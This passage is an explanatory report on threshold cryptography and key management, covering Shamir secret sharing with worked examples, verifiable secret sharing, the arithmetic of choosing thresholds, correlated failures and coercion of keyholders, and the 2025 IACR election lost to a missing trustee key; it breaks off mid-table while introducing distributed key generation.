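# Threshold cryptography, key ceremonies and key rotation as institutional design

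## Why powerful keys are shared, and the terms needed

Threshold cryptography divides the power to use a secret key among several holders, so that some minimum number of them must cooperate to use it. A cryptographic key is a large number that lets whoever knows it do something nobody else can, such as read encrypted files or put a digital signature on a document. Most keys protect little and can be looked after by one person or machine, but a few sit at the top of a hierarchy. A root signing key is used to certify other keys, which are used to certify further keys, until the chain reaches a website, a software update or a payment. The Domain Name System, the internet's directory of names, has a root key, as do certificate authorities, the organisations whose signatures let a browser check that it has reached the right site.

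Keys like these also need institutions to manage them. Someone has to create the key in front of witnesses, at an event called a key ceremony. Someone has to decide who may use it, and someone has to replace it before it becomes too old or too exposed, a process called key rotation.

If one person holds a root signing key, she can sign something she should not, be forced to sign, lose the key, or die without telling anyone where it is. *Time to Standardize Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives* (Brandão, Davidson and colleagues, 2019) gives the everyday example of a bank employee who signs off high-value transactions and goes rogue. The bank loses the money even though the software works perfectly.

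### Misuse and loss

Whether a key is misused or its holder is coerced, the people who rely on it receive a valid signature that the institution never authorised. The opposite failure is permanent loss of the key, and the obvious protection against either failure makes the other more likely. Shamir (1979) described this trade-off in *How to Share a Secret*. Keeping a single copy in a well-guarded place is the safest option against theft but the least reliable, because one breakdown, sudden death or act of sabotage ends all access. Keeping extra copies in other places solves that problem, but each additional copy could also be stolen.

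To illustrate the size of the effect with invented numbers, suppose that over some period each holder has a 5% chance of losing what she holds and a separate 5% chance of having it stolen.

| Arrangement | Permanent loss | Successful theft |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 5% | 5% |
| Three full copies | 0.01% | 14.3% |
| Three pieces, all needed | 14.3% | 0.01% |
| Three pieces, any two enough | 0.7% | 0.7% |

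Only the last row improves on the single copy in both columns. It is an example of a threshold, written t-of-n, in which any t of the n holders can act together and fewer than t cannot. Each holder's piece is called a share. Shamir suggested setting n to 2t − 1, as in 3-of-5, where the key can still be recovered after two shares are destroyed, but not by thieves who copy only two of the remaining three.

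A threshold also determines how many holders can block the key's use by refusing to take part. In a t-of-n scheme, such a group, called a blocking coalition, needs at least n − t + 1 members. That is three people in a 3-of-5 scheme and one person when all must agree. Shamir warned that giving every member a veto can paralyse a group.

In November 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research, the professional body of academic cryptographers, could not decrypt the result of its online election. It had given three trustees a portion each of the key material and required all three to take part in decryption, for the sound purpose of preventing any two from colluding to read individual votes or settle the outcome. There was no attack, but one trustee irretrievably lost his private key. The association's announcement, reproduced in a mailing-list post titled *When your security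 is too secure*, called the loss an honest human mistake and said the tally was technically impossible to obtain. According to heise online's *WTF*, this wiped out a month of voting for seven positions.

The table assumes that misfortunes strike keyholders independently, but determined thieves can target several keyholders at once. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history written at Sandia National Laboratories, opens with two such robberies. In 1983 six armed men entered the Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow, where two guards each knew part of the vault combination. An employee working with the robbers had told them who these guards were. The robbers poured liquid accelerant over both guards, who then gave in. The robbers left with three tons of gold. In 2004 a gang in Northern Ireland seized the family of one official of the Northern Bank and the wife of his supervisor. The two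 men, who both had keys to the vault, went to work as usual the next day, waited for their colleagues to leave and let the robbers in. The bank lost £26.5 million.

Requiring two people to act together is a good defence against one dishonest insider, but a much weaker one against an outsider who can find and threaten both at the same time. The protection therefore depends on how many holders there are, how far apart they live and who knows their names.

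### Private keys, public keys and what they do

Modern systems mostly create signing keys in pairs. The owner keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. To sign a message, the owner's software uses a formula to compute a number, the signature, from the message and the private key. To verify the signature, anyone can put it, the message and the public key into a second formula, which returns yes or no. If even one letter of the message has changed since it was signed, the formula returns no.

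Encryption uses a key pair in the reverse order. Anyone can use the public key to scramble data, but only the private key can unscramble it. The encrypted data might be ballots, company records or the weights of an AI model, the learned numbers that are enough to run it.

A relying party is anyone whose software acts on a signature. That software can't verify every key using another key, so its makers build in one or more public keys, called trust anchors, that it accepts without further proof.

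Losing a decryption key means losing the data, as happened with the cryptologists' ballots. After a signing key is lost, old signatures can still be verified, since that takes only the public key. But the owner cannot make new ones, and every relying party needs a new public key from a source it has reason to believe. This is a serious problem for a root key, because no higher key can certify the replacement.

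In *Recommendation for Key Management*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Barker and Barker (2025) advise against backing up private signing keys in most cases, because a second copy weakens the claim that only the owner could have signed. They allow exceptions where the owner, such as a certificate authority, could not get a new public key to everyone in time. Even then, they say the owner should use the recovered key only for the immediate need and replace it as soon as possible. As an alternative to backup, they suggest creating a second key pair and distributing its public key before anyone needs it.

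Most schemes for sharing keys rely on two pieces of arithmetic. The first is arithmetic modulo a prime number p, which works like a clock with p hours. After each step, you keep only the remainder on division by p. Modulo 11, 9 + 5 is 3, and 7 × 8 is 1. Because 11 is prime, every number except zero can be multiplied by some number to give 1, so division works too. For example, dividing by 7 means multiplying by 8.

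The second is a public key of the form g^x, where g is a fixed number that everyone knows and x is the private key. For example, if g = 2 and the arithmetic is modulo 23, the powers of 2 run 2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12, 1 and then repeat. If the private key is 7, the public key is 2^7 = 128, which leaves a remainder of 13. Computing 13 from 7 takes a few multiplications, but recovering 7 from 13 means finding the exponent, known as the discrete logarithm. In this example, anyone can find it by counting along the list. With a prime hundreds of digits long and a well-chosen g, no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer find it in a useful time, though a large enough quantum computer could. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) lists the El Gamal algorithm of 1985 as one that uses this difficulty for both signing and encryption. Elliptic-curve systems keep the same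 structure but use points on a curve in place of the multiplied numbers, which permits shorter keys.

What makes g^x so useful for sharing is that exponents add when powers multiply. Suppose one person privately picks 3 and another picks 4. They publish 2^3 = 8 and 2^4 = 16. Anyone can multiply 8 by 16 and get 128, or 13 modulo 23. That is the public key for the private key 7, and nobody has ever written down a 7. (The list of powers above has eleven entries, so the exponents themselves follow arithmetic modulo 11. Designers look for lists of prime length, because the sharing schemes have to divide exponents.)

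### Four arrangements that people confuse

Four common methods put a key under the control of several people, and even specialists mix up their names. The practical difference is where the private key is when it is used.

Under dual control, the key stays in one piece and two people must be present to reach it. Shirey defines it as a procedure in which two or more entities, usually people, act together so that none can access the resource alone. The standard example is a safe with two locks, and Barker and Barker suggest a safe with dual access control for the key at the top of a hierarchy of storage keys. The weakness is that anyone left alone with the open safe, even for a minute, can take the whole key.

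Dual control is often paired with split knowledge, meaning that no one person knows the whole key. A payment-card security rule, reproduced by myctrl.tools, requires both when staff handle unencrypted keys by hand, and adds that a key merely cut into two parts does not qualify. Cutting a 128-bit key in half would leave each holder with only 64 unknown bits to guess, a search 2^64 times smaller than for the whole key.

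Secret sharing removes the need to keep a whole copy of the key. The owner splits the key into shares, and the holders combine enough of them to rebuild it when they need it. With a suitable method, of which Shamir's is the best known, too few shares reveal nothing about the key. Shamir's example was a company that signs its cheques digitally. Each executive carries a magnetic card with one share. The signing device accepts any three cards, rebuilds a temporary copy of the key, signs the cheque and destroys the copy. Shamir observed that the device needs no protection against inspection because it contains no secret. This is true between signings, but during a signing the device holds the whole key, and it can keep the key if someone has altered it beforehand. Brandão and colleagues therefore treat secret sharing as protection for secrets at rest.

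In threshold signing the holders never rebuild the key. Each holder's machine computes a partial result from its own share, and the partial results combine into a signature. Brandão and Peralta (2026), in *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, ask for schemes whose output is interchangeable with that of the ordinary, single-key version. Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024), in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, specify a scheme in which the holders, after two rounds of messages, produce a signature that anyone can verify as if a single signer had made it. Relying parties therefore don't have to change anything, and they cannot tell from the signature that a group was involved. The same idea works for decryption, and the cryptologists' election used it with a threshold of three out of three.

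Sharing a key also adds risk, because the holders' machines have to exchange messages and each new connection can be attacked. Brandão and colleagues say that a nominal threshold is not enough to make a system safer than a conventional one. Standardisation is also at an early stage, and NIST scheduled 24 preview talks on candidate schemes for September and October 2026, ahead of full submissions.

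Multisignatures take the least mathematics because there is no common key to split. Each holder signs with a separate key pair, and the verifier counts the valid signatures. Sigstore, a project that provides signing tools for open-source software, protects its root this way, with five keyholders and a default requirement of three signatures. The relying party's software must store all five public keys and the counting rule, which is more than threshold signing requires, but it can identify which keyholders signed. If one keyholder loses a key, the others can sign a new list of keys that omits the lost one.

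### Mathematics, hardware or rules

Three different things can support the claim that no one can use a key alone, and most real systems rely on all three.

Some security guarantees are mathematical. To someone who holds two shares of a 3-of-5 secret made by Shamir's method, every possible value of the key is equally likely, and no amount of computing power can narrow the possibilities. A public key of the form g^x gives a weaker guarantee, that the private key x stays secret as long as nobody finds a fast way to compute discrete logarithms.

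The assurance that hardware provides comes from engineering and testing rather than mathematical proof. Sigstore's five keyholders keep their keys on YubiKeys, small plug-in devices that sign internally and are designed not to release the key. A flaw in the chip could let a thief extract the key even if the cryptography were sound, and the keyholders take much of the device's security on the manufacturer's word.

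Sharing a key also depends on rules that cryptography does not check. Sigstore's *A New Kind of Trust Root* describes the selection of five keyholders from different companies, industries and regions, and a plan for them to create their keys on a live stream. If one company hired three of the five, every signature would still verify. A threshold scheme counts shares or signatures, and only an institution can ensure that they belong to people who would not all give in to the same employer, court or gang. Chaum (1979), in *Computer Systems Established, Maintained, and Trusted by Mutually Suspicious Groups*, argued that organisations that distrust one another could build a computer system they all trust if they can agree on a workable design, but cryptography does not supply that agreement.

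The supports also differ in what people can do once things go wrong. A committee can waive a rule but not the arithmetic. When the cryptologists lost their third key, their association could not decrypt the ballots, regardless of its bylaws, its board or the goodwill of all three trustees. It could still change the procedure, so it annulled the vote and called a new one. Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* reports that any two of the three trustees would be enough to decrypt the new ballots.

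## Splitting a secret into shares

Suppose eleven scientists want to lock their papers in a cabinet that any six of them can open but no five can. With ordinary padlocks, this takes 462 locks, and each scientist carries 252 keys. Every group of five must lack the key to some lock, and everyone outside the group must have it, so each of the 462 possible groups of five needs its own lock. Shamir opened his 1979 paper with this puzzle, which he took from a textbook. He then showed that arithmetic can replace the locks, so that each scientist needs only one number.

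### Shamir's scheme

It takes two points to fix a straight line, because lines in every direction pass through any single point. It takes three to fix a curve of the form a + bx + cx². In general, it takes t points to fix a polynomial of degree t − 1, meaning a formula whose highest power of x is x^(t−1). A t-of-n scheme hides the secret in such a polynomial and gives each holder one point on it.

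The person who splits the secret, known as the dealer, works modulo a prime larger than both the secret and the number of holders. To share the secret 42 among five people so that any three can recover it, 97 will do. The dealer makes 42 the constant term and picks the other two coefficients at random from 0 to 96. Say they come out as 10 and 3:

f(x) = 42 + 10x + 3x² (mod 97)

Holder 1 gets f(1), holder 2 gets f(2), and so on. The five shares are 55, 74, 2, 33 and 70. (The third is 2 because f(3) comes to 99, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 97.) The secret is f(0), which the dealer gives to nobody.

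Any three holders could now solve for the whole polynomial, but they only want the constant term, and a method called Lagrange interpolation gets it directly. They multiply each share by a coefficient that depends only on who is present, then add the results. Holder i's coefficient is the product of j/(j − i) over the other holders j who take part. If holders 1, 3 and 5 meet, holder 1's coefficient is 3/2 × 5/4, or 15/8. Modulo 97, dividing by 8 means multiplying by 85, since 8 × 85 = 680 leaves 1, so 15/8 becomes 14. Holder 3's coefficient is −5/4, which becomes 23, and holder 5's is 3/8, which becomes 61. Then

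14 × 55 + 23 × 2 + 61 × 70 = 5086 = 52 × 97 + 42.

A different group of three holders would use different coefficients and also recover 42. Splitting a real key works the same way but with a much larger prime, and each share is about as long as the secret. Adding a sixth holder takes one more point, f(6), and leaves the existing shares unchanged.

The meaning of t varies between schemes, so anyone comparing them should check it. *NOMAI* (Sun, Sadia and Roy Chowdhury, 2026) describes a system in which users' devices help train an AI model without seeing its weights. It uses t for the largest number of shares that reveals nothing, so the example above would have t = 2.

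### Why two shares reveal nothing

Suppose holders 1 and 3 collude. Anyone can compute the three coefficients, so the two holders know that the secret is 14 × 55 + 23 × 2 + 61y, or 40 + 61y modulo 97, where y is holder 5's share. As y runs from 0 to 96, the result takes every value from 0 to 96 exactly once. For example, the secret is 42 if y is 70 and 0 if y is 55.

They also have no reason to favour one value of y over another. The dealer chose among 97 × 97 = 9,409 equally likely pairs of random coefficients, and for each possible secret, exactly one of those pairs produces the shares 55 and 2. A faster computer doesn't help, because all 97 possible secrets fit the two shares equally well.

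Cryptographers call this perfect secrecy. The colluders learn nothing about the secret from two shares, but they may still be able to guess it. If the secret is a four-digit PIN, they can try all 10,000 possibilities.

Programming mistakes can also easily weaken the guarantee. If the program used ordinary positive whole numbers instead of arithmetic modulo a prime, holder 1's share of 55 would show that the secret was below 55. A programmer might also require a nonzero x² coefficient so that the curve is never just a line, but this would let the two colluders rule out 33, the constant term of the line through their points. Ruling out one candidate hardly matters when the prime is very large. A predictable random-number generator is a much more serious flaw, because someone who can guess the coefficients needs only one share to recover the secret.

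The proof also doesn't cover an attacker who learns a little of every share, perhaps through a flaw common to all the holders' devices. *Local Leakage Resilience of Shamir Secret Sharing* (2026) proves that when the threshold is half the holders or slightly less, an attacker who learns one bit of each share learns almost nothing about the secret. For much lower thresholds, Nielsen and Simkin had already found an attack that needs only one bit from each share, though it is inefficient. The protection in the new proof grows with the number of holders, so it is weak for a group of five.

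George Blakley presented a geometric scheme in June 1979, a few months before Shamir's appeared in print. For a threshold of three, the secret is a point in space and each share is a plane through it. Three planes meet only at that point, but two meet in a line, so two holders know that the secret lies on that line, which is more than two holders know in Shamir's scheme. The dealer can prevent this leak by using only one of the point's coordinates as the secret and choosing the planes so that this coordinate takes every possible value along the line where any two of them meet. Shamir called Blakley's scheme somewhat less efficient than his own. Describing a plane takes several numbers, whereas each holder in Shamir's scheme needs only one.

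### Rules that a threshold cannot express

A plain threshold treats all holders alike. Shamir suggested giving important people more shares. If a company's president has three shares, each vice-president has two and each executive has one, a threshold of three lets the president sign alone or a vice-president sign with one executive.

Giving some people extra shares can't express every rule. Benaloh and Leichter (1990), in *Generalized Secret Sharing and Monotone Functions*, considered four people and the rule "A with B, or C with D". A and B together must reach the threshold, so at least one of them must hold at least half the shares needed. The same is true of C and D. Those two people could therefore recover the secret together, which the rule forbids.

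A secret's access structure is the full list of groups that may recover it. Suppose two organisations appoint three keyholders each and agree that recovery needs two from each side. A 4-of-6 threshold would let all three people from one organisation recover the secret with only one person from the other, and no weighting of the keyholders would enforce the agreed rule.

Benaloh and Leichter write such a rule as a formula and split the secret one operator at a time. At an "and", the dealer replaces the secret with random numbers that add up to it. At an "or", the dealer gives each branch a copy. At a threshold, the dealer uses Shamir's scheme. Here the formula is "two of the first three, and two of the second three". The dealer draws a random number, say 60, and computes 42 − 60, which is 79 modulo 97. The dealer shares 60 within the first organisation and 79 within the second, using a separate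 2-of-3 scheme for each. Two people from each organisation can recover 60 and 79, which add up to 139, or 42 modulo 97. If all three keyholders in the first organisation collude, they learn only 60, which the dealer chose independently of the secret.

Each person still has only one number to keep. Under more complicated rules, the same person can appear in many parts of the formula and need a share for each. *Resolving the Worst-Case Complexity of Linear Secret Sharing* (Nir, 2026) proved that, for any rule, 2^(⌈n/2⌉−1) + 1 numbers per holder are enough, where n is the number of holders and ⌈n/2⌉ is half of n, rounded up. That is 17 numbers each for ten holders and 16,385 each for thirty. Nir found some of the constructions and proofs in conversations with two AI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.

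It is unclear how much of this extra length is unavoidable. *Secret Sharing at the Shannon Ceiling* (Williamson, 2026) constructs a rule for thirty holders under which someone's share must be at least 5.5 times as long as the secret, far below 16,385. For a handful of keyholders and a rule that fits in one sentence, the extra length is negligible either way.

### False shares and dishonest dealers

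Perfect secrecy assumes that everyone reports the right number. *How To Share a Secret with Cheaters* (Tompa and Woll, 1988) showed how much one liar can gain. Suppose holder 1 knows he will meet holders 3 and 5, so his coefficient will be 14. Since 14 × 7 is 98, or 1 modulo 97, lowering his share by 7 lowers the result by exactly 1. He announces 48 instead of 55. The group computes 41 and sees nothing wrong with it, while he adds 1 and is the only person who knows the secret.

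Tompa and Woll fix this by giving each holder a random, private position on the curve instead of the public positions 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so the liar can no longer work out the coefficients. If the prime is much larger than any possible secret, a false share will almost certainly produce a number too large to be the secret, and the others will notice.

But by then the liar has seen the other holders' shares and can compute the real secret. To guard against this, the dealer can hide the secret at a random place in a long sequence of dummy values, which the holders rebuild one at a time. With 100 entries, the liar has about a 1% chance of picking the right moment to lie.

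A dishonest or careless dealer can do more damage. If the dealer sends holder 5 the number 71 instead of 70, holders 1, 2 and 3 will still recover 42, while holders 1, 3 and 5 will get 6. Nobody finds out until they need the secret, and even then they may not know which answer is correct.

*A Practical Scheme for Non-interactive Verifiable Secret Sharing* (Feldman, 1987) describes a scheme that lets holders check their shares on receipt. In the simplified form now in common use, the dealer publishes a commitment to each coefficient of the polynomial. A commitment is a number that ties the dealer to a value without openly stating it, and here it has the same form as a public key, g^x.

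In the example, g can be 16 and the arithmetic modulo 389, because the powers of 16 then repeat every 97 steps, which matches the arithmetic of the shares. The dealer publishes 16^42, 16^10 and 16^3, which come to 25, 216 and 206. Holder 1's share should be 42 + 10 + 3. Because exponents add when powers multiply, 16 raised to her share should equal 25 × 216 × 206, which leaves 249. She computes 16^55 and gets 249. For holder i, the check is

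g^(share) = C₀ × C₁^i × C₂^(i²),

where C₀, C₁ and C₂ are the three published numbers. Nobody has to reveal a share on the day of dealing, and holders can apply the same check to each other's shares at recovery. The liar's 48 would give 16^48, which is 97 and not 249, so the others would know at once that he was the one who lied.

With these commitments, the scheme no longer has perfect secrecy. The first commitment, 25, is 16^42, so a fast way to compute discrete logarithms would now reveal the secret. If the secret is a private signing key, the commitment gives away nothing new, because g^x is the public key, which everyone already has. The loss matters more for a safe combination or a file-encryption key.

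*Non-Interactive and Information-Theoretic Secure Verifiable Secret Sharing* (Pedersen, 1992) restored perfect secrecy by adding a second base, h. The dealer commits to a secret s by publishing g^s × h^r, where r is random. For every possible s, exactly one r would give the same published number, so the commitment reveals nothing about s. The dealer does the same for the polynomial's other coefficients, and each holder receives two numbers instead of one.

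Pedersen's scheme fails if the dealer knows the exponent d for which h = g^d, because the dealer could then hand out inconsistent shares that pass the check. Its security therefore depends on a decision about whom to trust with choosing g and h. Pedersen had either a trusted centre choose them or the participants choose them jointly by coin-flipping.

Feldman's commitments stop even a dealer with unlimited computing power from passing off inconsistent shares, but an attacker with the same power could find the secret. Pedersen's commitments hide the secret from such an attacker, but a dealer with that power could cheat. Pedersen's scheme has an advantage for a secret that has to last decades, because a dishonest dealer must find d before the last share goes out, while an attacker who has saved Feldman's commitments can keep working on them for as long as the secret matters.

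Pedersen also proved that no scheme of this kind, in which only the dealer sends messages, can give both guarantees. If no false share could ever pass the check, two colluding holders could try every possible third share until one passed, then use it to recover the secret.

Neither check can show that the dealer has deleted the secret, because a dealer can send out five valid shares and still keep a copy of the key. Distributed key generation removes the dealer by having the holders create the key jointly, so that nobody ever has the whole key.

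### After the holders rebuild the secret

Even with honest shares and no dealer, someone has to reconstruct the secret to use it, and after that the threshold no longer protects it. Whoever runs the recovery has the number 42 and can use it alone, as often as she likes, or give it to someone else. The device in Shamir's cheque-signing example could likewise go on to sign cheques that no executive had approved, and no calculation can confirm that it has destroyed the key.

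Who receives the shares also matters. In Feldman's protocol, each holder broadcasts a share to all the others, so every participant learns the secret, including those who contributed nothing. Sending the shares to one trusted person exposes the secret only to that person, but gives them the sole control the group set out to avoid.

Giving everyone new shares afterwards doesn't help against someone who kept the secret, because the new shares still reconstruct 42. A new signing key does help, once relying parties have stopped accepting the old one. A new encryption key doesn't protect files already encrypted with the old one, because anyone who has the old key and a copy of a file can still read it.

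An institution that relies on secret sharing therefore has to control the room, the machine and the people every time it rebuilds the key. This is manageable for a backup key needed perhaps once in ten years, but much harder for a key used for signing every day.

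## Choosing how many holders must agree

Shamir's scheme works at any threshold, so an institution that uses it has to choose one. Like a constitution, the threshold determines how many people can act for the group and how many can stop the rest from acting. Shamir pointed out that an institution can choose the threshold and the total number of shares so that any large enough majority can act and any large enough minority can block it.

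With seven holders and a threshold of three, any three people can use the key even if the other four object. Two separate groups of three could sign contradictory statements on the same day. A threshold of five rules this out, since any two groups of five have at least three members in common. But any three holders can then prevent the other four from using the key by not taking part.

When any t of n holders can use a key, misusing it takes t holders and blocking its use takes n − t + 1. These two numbers always add up to n + 1, so with seven holders the total is eight. Raising the threshold by one therefore means that misuse takes one more person and blocking takes one fewer. The only way to make both harder is to add holders.

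### The arithmetic of misuse and loss

Suppose that over some period each holder has a probability p of being corrupt, meaning that she misuses her share or lets someone else have it. She also has a probability q of losing the share or becoming unavailable. If one holder's fate has no bearing on another's, the chance that at least t holders are corrupt is

P(misuse) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k), for k from t to n,

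where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n. The chance of loss has the same form but starts at the size of a blocking coalition:

P(loss) = Σ C(n, k) × q^k × (1 − q)^(n−k), for k from n − t + 1 to n.

Suppose a 3-of-7 scheme in which p and q are both 10%, an invented figure. There are 35 ways to choose three holders from seven, so the probability that exactly three are corrupt is 35 × 0.1³ × 0.9⁴, or 2.30%. Exactly four adds 0.26% and five or more adds 0.018%, so the probability that at least three are corrupt is about 2.6%. The probability of loss is only 0.018%, because it requires at least five missing holders.

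| Threshold | Holders needed for misuse | Holders needed to block | Chance of misuse | Chance of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-3 | 3 | 1 | 0.1% | 27% |
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 2 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 3-of-7 | 3 | 5 | 2.6% | 0.018% |
| 4-of-7 | 4 | 4 | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| 5-of-7 | 5 | 3 | 0.018% | 2.6% |

The DNS root uses both 3-of-7 and 5-of-7 thresholds, for different jobs. Neither is safer in general. An institution that can replace a signing key, even with some difficulty, may prefer losing the key to seeing it misused, which favors a higher threshold. A lower threshold makes more sense for the only key to an encrypted archive, because losing that key means losing the archive.

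The choice also depends on whether holders are more likely to be careless or corrupt. If p is 1% and q is still 10%, the chance of misuse under 3-of-7 falls to about 0.003%. Few institutions should then move to 5-of-7, which would cut the chance of misuse further, to about two in a billion, but raise the chance of loss from 0.018% to 2.6%.

The table understates the risk of high thresholds, because a corrupt holder can also refuse to take part. If each holder has a 10% chance of being corrupt and a separate 10% chance of being unavailable, her chance of failing to cooperate can be as high as 19%. The chance that 5-of-7 cannot act then rises from 2.6% to 13%, while for 3-of-7 it reaches only 0.37%. A refusal, unlike the destruction of a share, may be temporary, but that may not help in an emergency.

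NIST's *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives* warns that a threshold system can end up less secure than a single device if it runs for long enough and bad components are never restored. Suppose the 10% is an annual risk of corruption and nobody replaces holders or shares. After seven years, a single holder has a 52% chance of having been corrupted, while the chance of misuse under 4-of-7 is 55%. A majority threshold is safer than a single holder only while each holder's chance of having been corrupted is below 50%.

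### The cryptologists' election

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) used a 3-of-3 arrangement for its 2025 election, so it lost the result when one trustee's key was lost. The IACR (2025) said in its statement of 21 November that the three members of its election committee had been the trustees, in accordance with its bylaws. The public page of Helios, the voting system, showed that two trustees had uploaded their partial results and one had not.

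The association scheduled the repeat vote for 21 November to 20 December, with the same candidates and electoral roll. It lowered the threshold to 2-of-3 and promised the trustees a clear written procedure for before and during the election. Moti Yung, who had lost the key, resigned as trustee, and Michel Abdalla, the association's president, took his place.

heise online remarked that the cryptologists had apparently considered collusion between two trustees a much greater risk than locking themselves out. At 10% per holder, the new threshold cuts the chance of loss from 27% to 2.8% and raises the chance of misuse from 0.1% to 2.8%. Ten per cent is surely too high for an election that lasts a month, but the pattern is the same at 1%. The chance of loss is then 3% under 3-of-3 and 0.03% under 2-of-3, while the chance of misuse rises from one in a million to 0.03%.

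The association gave up its guarantee that no two trustees could read the ballots. Adding two trustees and moving to 3-of-5 would have preserved it while tolerating two lost keys. If each holder had a 10% chance of misusing their key and a 10% chance of losing it, the overall probabilities of misuse and loss would each be 0.86%. The association would have had to find two more people who would look after a key and turn up when needed.

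### Failures that arrive together

All these figures hold only if the holders' failures are independent. The association's trustees shared a profession and an institution. IACR board minutes from August 2025 list them as Francisco Rodríguez-Henríquez, Moti Yung and Dario Fiore, and the October minutes list all three among the board's elected and appointed members. These ties did not cause the loss, since under 3-of-3 one person's mistake was enough. But under 2-of-3, ballot secrecy depends on two colleagues not colluding, and Abdalla came from the same board.

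Reliability engineers have studied this problem for decades, mostly in industrial plants. Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, separates the root cause, which explains why one item failed, from the coupling factor, which explains why several did. He says that looking for coupling factors means looking for similarities, such as shared hardware, software, procedures, staff or location. Keyholders might also have the same employer, live under the same government or take the same flight to the ceremony.

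Suppose all seven holders keep their shares on the same model of device, and there is a 1% chance that someone finds a flaw and uses it to extract every share. To keep each holder's total risk at 10%, her separate, personal risk must be 9.1%, because 1 − 0.99 × 0.909 is 0.1. For 5-of-7, the chance of misuse is the chance of the flaw plus the chance that five holders fail separately without it:

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00011 = 0.0101

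That is about 1%, or 57 times the 0.018% in the table, although no individual holder has become riskier. For 3-of-7, the same flaw raises the chance of misuse only from 2.6% to 3.0%. A common cause adds the most risk to the schemes that looked safest when holders were assumed to be independent. Adding more holders with the same device doesn't help, because even a 15-of-21 scheme would have a 1% chance of misuse from the flaw alone.

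This calculation is a version of the beta-factor model used in engineering. The model mainly assumes that every component in a group fails when the common cause occurs, according to PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a page of software documentation. This assumption is crude, since a real flaw might affect only some of the devices, but leaving out common causes is worse. Zio (2025), in lecture slides on risk assessment, says that omitting them leads to a gross underestimation of risk, and that highly redundant systems still fail because of dependent failures.

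NIST gives the example of a bug in an operating system that all the components share. An attacker who has found it may need almost no more effort to compromise all of them than to compromise one. NIST's remedy is to vary things such as the components' location, vendor, operating system and processor design.

An institution can turn this into a rule for appointments and purchases. Under 3-of-7, three holders with the same employer can use the key, and under 5-of-7, three can block its use. In both cases, no more than two holders should share an employer, a country or a make of device, so the institution needs at least four of each. Under 4-of-7, the limit is three holders, so three of each are enough. A majority threshold therefore allows the most holders to share an employer, country or make of device.

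Failures with a common cause can happen at different times. Rausand describes gas detectors in a room that has become more humid. The damp makes every detector more likely to fail, but a long time may pass between one failure and the next. Memory sticks from the same faulty batch could behave similarly. Holders who wait until they need the key may find that several shares have failed, but if they test their shares every few months, they have a good chance of discovering the first failures while enough working shares remain.

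### Collusion and coercion

Simmons (1990) observed in *How to (Really) Share a Secret* that engineers protect against random breakdowns by adding spare parts, but a person may fail deliberately and hide it. Redundancy among people therefore usually means requiring two or more of them to agree, as in the two-man rule for nuclear weapons.

Simmons also imagined a treaty under which an action needs two members of an American team and two members of a Russian team. Benaloh and Leichter's method can enforce this kind of rule, which changes who can block an action as well as who can take it. If each team has three members, any two members of one team can block the action, whereas a plain 4-of-6 threshold would require three people to block it. The treaty therefore gives each country a veto, which is presumably what both would want. An institution that only wants to keep any one country from taking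 control can use a plain threshold and limit how many holders live in each country.

Such a limit works because a court can jail a holder for refusing to give up her share only if it can reach her. Under 5-of-7, with at most two holders in each country, a government would need help from at least one other government to block the key and at least two others to use it. The mathematics does not enforce this protection, which can fail if allied governments cooperate or if a multinational employer gives the same order to its staff in seven countries. If the holders have to travel to one building to use the key, the same police force can reach all of them while they are there.

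Dispersal also makes it harder to assemble the holders. If longer journeys raise each holder's chance of being absent from 10% to 20%, the chance that a 5-of-7 group cannot act rises from 2.6% to 15%. For a 3-of-7 group, that chance stays under 0.5%. These figures again assume that absences are independent, but closed borders can stop most of the holders from travelling at once, as the DNS root's managers found during the COVID-19 pandemic.

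Whether to publish the holders' names is a harder question. A public list would help attackers choose their targets. The Brink's-Mat robbers needed an insider to tell them which guards knew the combination, and NIST describes adaptive attackers, who choose their targets by observing who does what in the system. But if the names are secret, outsiders cannot check that the holders have different employers, or even that they are seven different people. NIST warns of the Sybil attack, in which one party poses as several and so defeats any fixed threshold.

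Naming holders publicly also puts their reputations at stake, and NIST notes that the prospect of detection may deter malicious behaviour. Deterrence works best when misuse is likely to be discovered. Someone who forges a signature usually has to show it to somebody, but whether investigators can then tell which holders took part depends on the scheme. Two election trustees who secretly decrypt ballots may leave no trace. Deterrence also does little to stop a holder whose family is being held hostage, because she fears the kidnappers more than exposure.

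Publishing the holders' names seems easier to justify for a key that the public relies on, because strangers have little other reason to believe that the holders are independent. The institution then has to make each named person less useful to a kidnapper. It can raise the threshold, though this makes the key easier to block, or keep the shares in a guarded building instead of at the holders' homes. Simmons described a "prepositioned" scheme, in which even all the holders together learn nothing about the key until someone sends them one more piece of information. He had military alerts in mind, when there might be time to send only a short message. A gang that seized every holder between uses would be unable to get the key from them. But whoever keeps the extra piece can block use of the key single-handedly by withholding or losing it, which makes that person a target for threats too.

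## Signing together without assembling the key

Secret sharing alone exposes the whole key when the dealer splits it and when the holders rebuild it, whatever threshold the institution chooses. A group that combines distributed key generation with threshold signing avoids both exposures, so its key never exists in one place.

### Creating a key that nobody has seen

In distributed key generation, every holder acts as a dealer. Each one picks a random number, splits it into shares for the group by Shamir's method, and publishes Feldman's commitments so that the others can check their shares. The private key is the sum of all the random numbers, which nobody computes.

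This example has three holders, a threshold of two and the same small numbers as before, so shares are modulo 97 and public values are powers of 16 modulo 389. The holders pick 20, 30 and 89, and hide them in the lines 20 + 60x, 30 + 25x and 89 + 22x.

| | To holder 1 | To holder 2 | To holder 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From holder 1 | 80 | 43 | 6 |
| From holder 2 | 55 | 80 | 8 |
| From holder 3 | 14 | 36 | 58 |
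| Total, modulo 97 | 52 | 62 | 72 |

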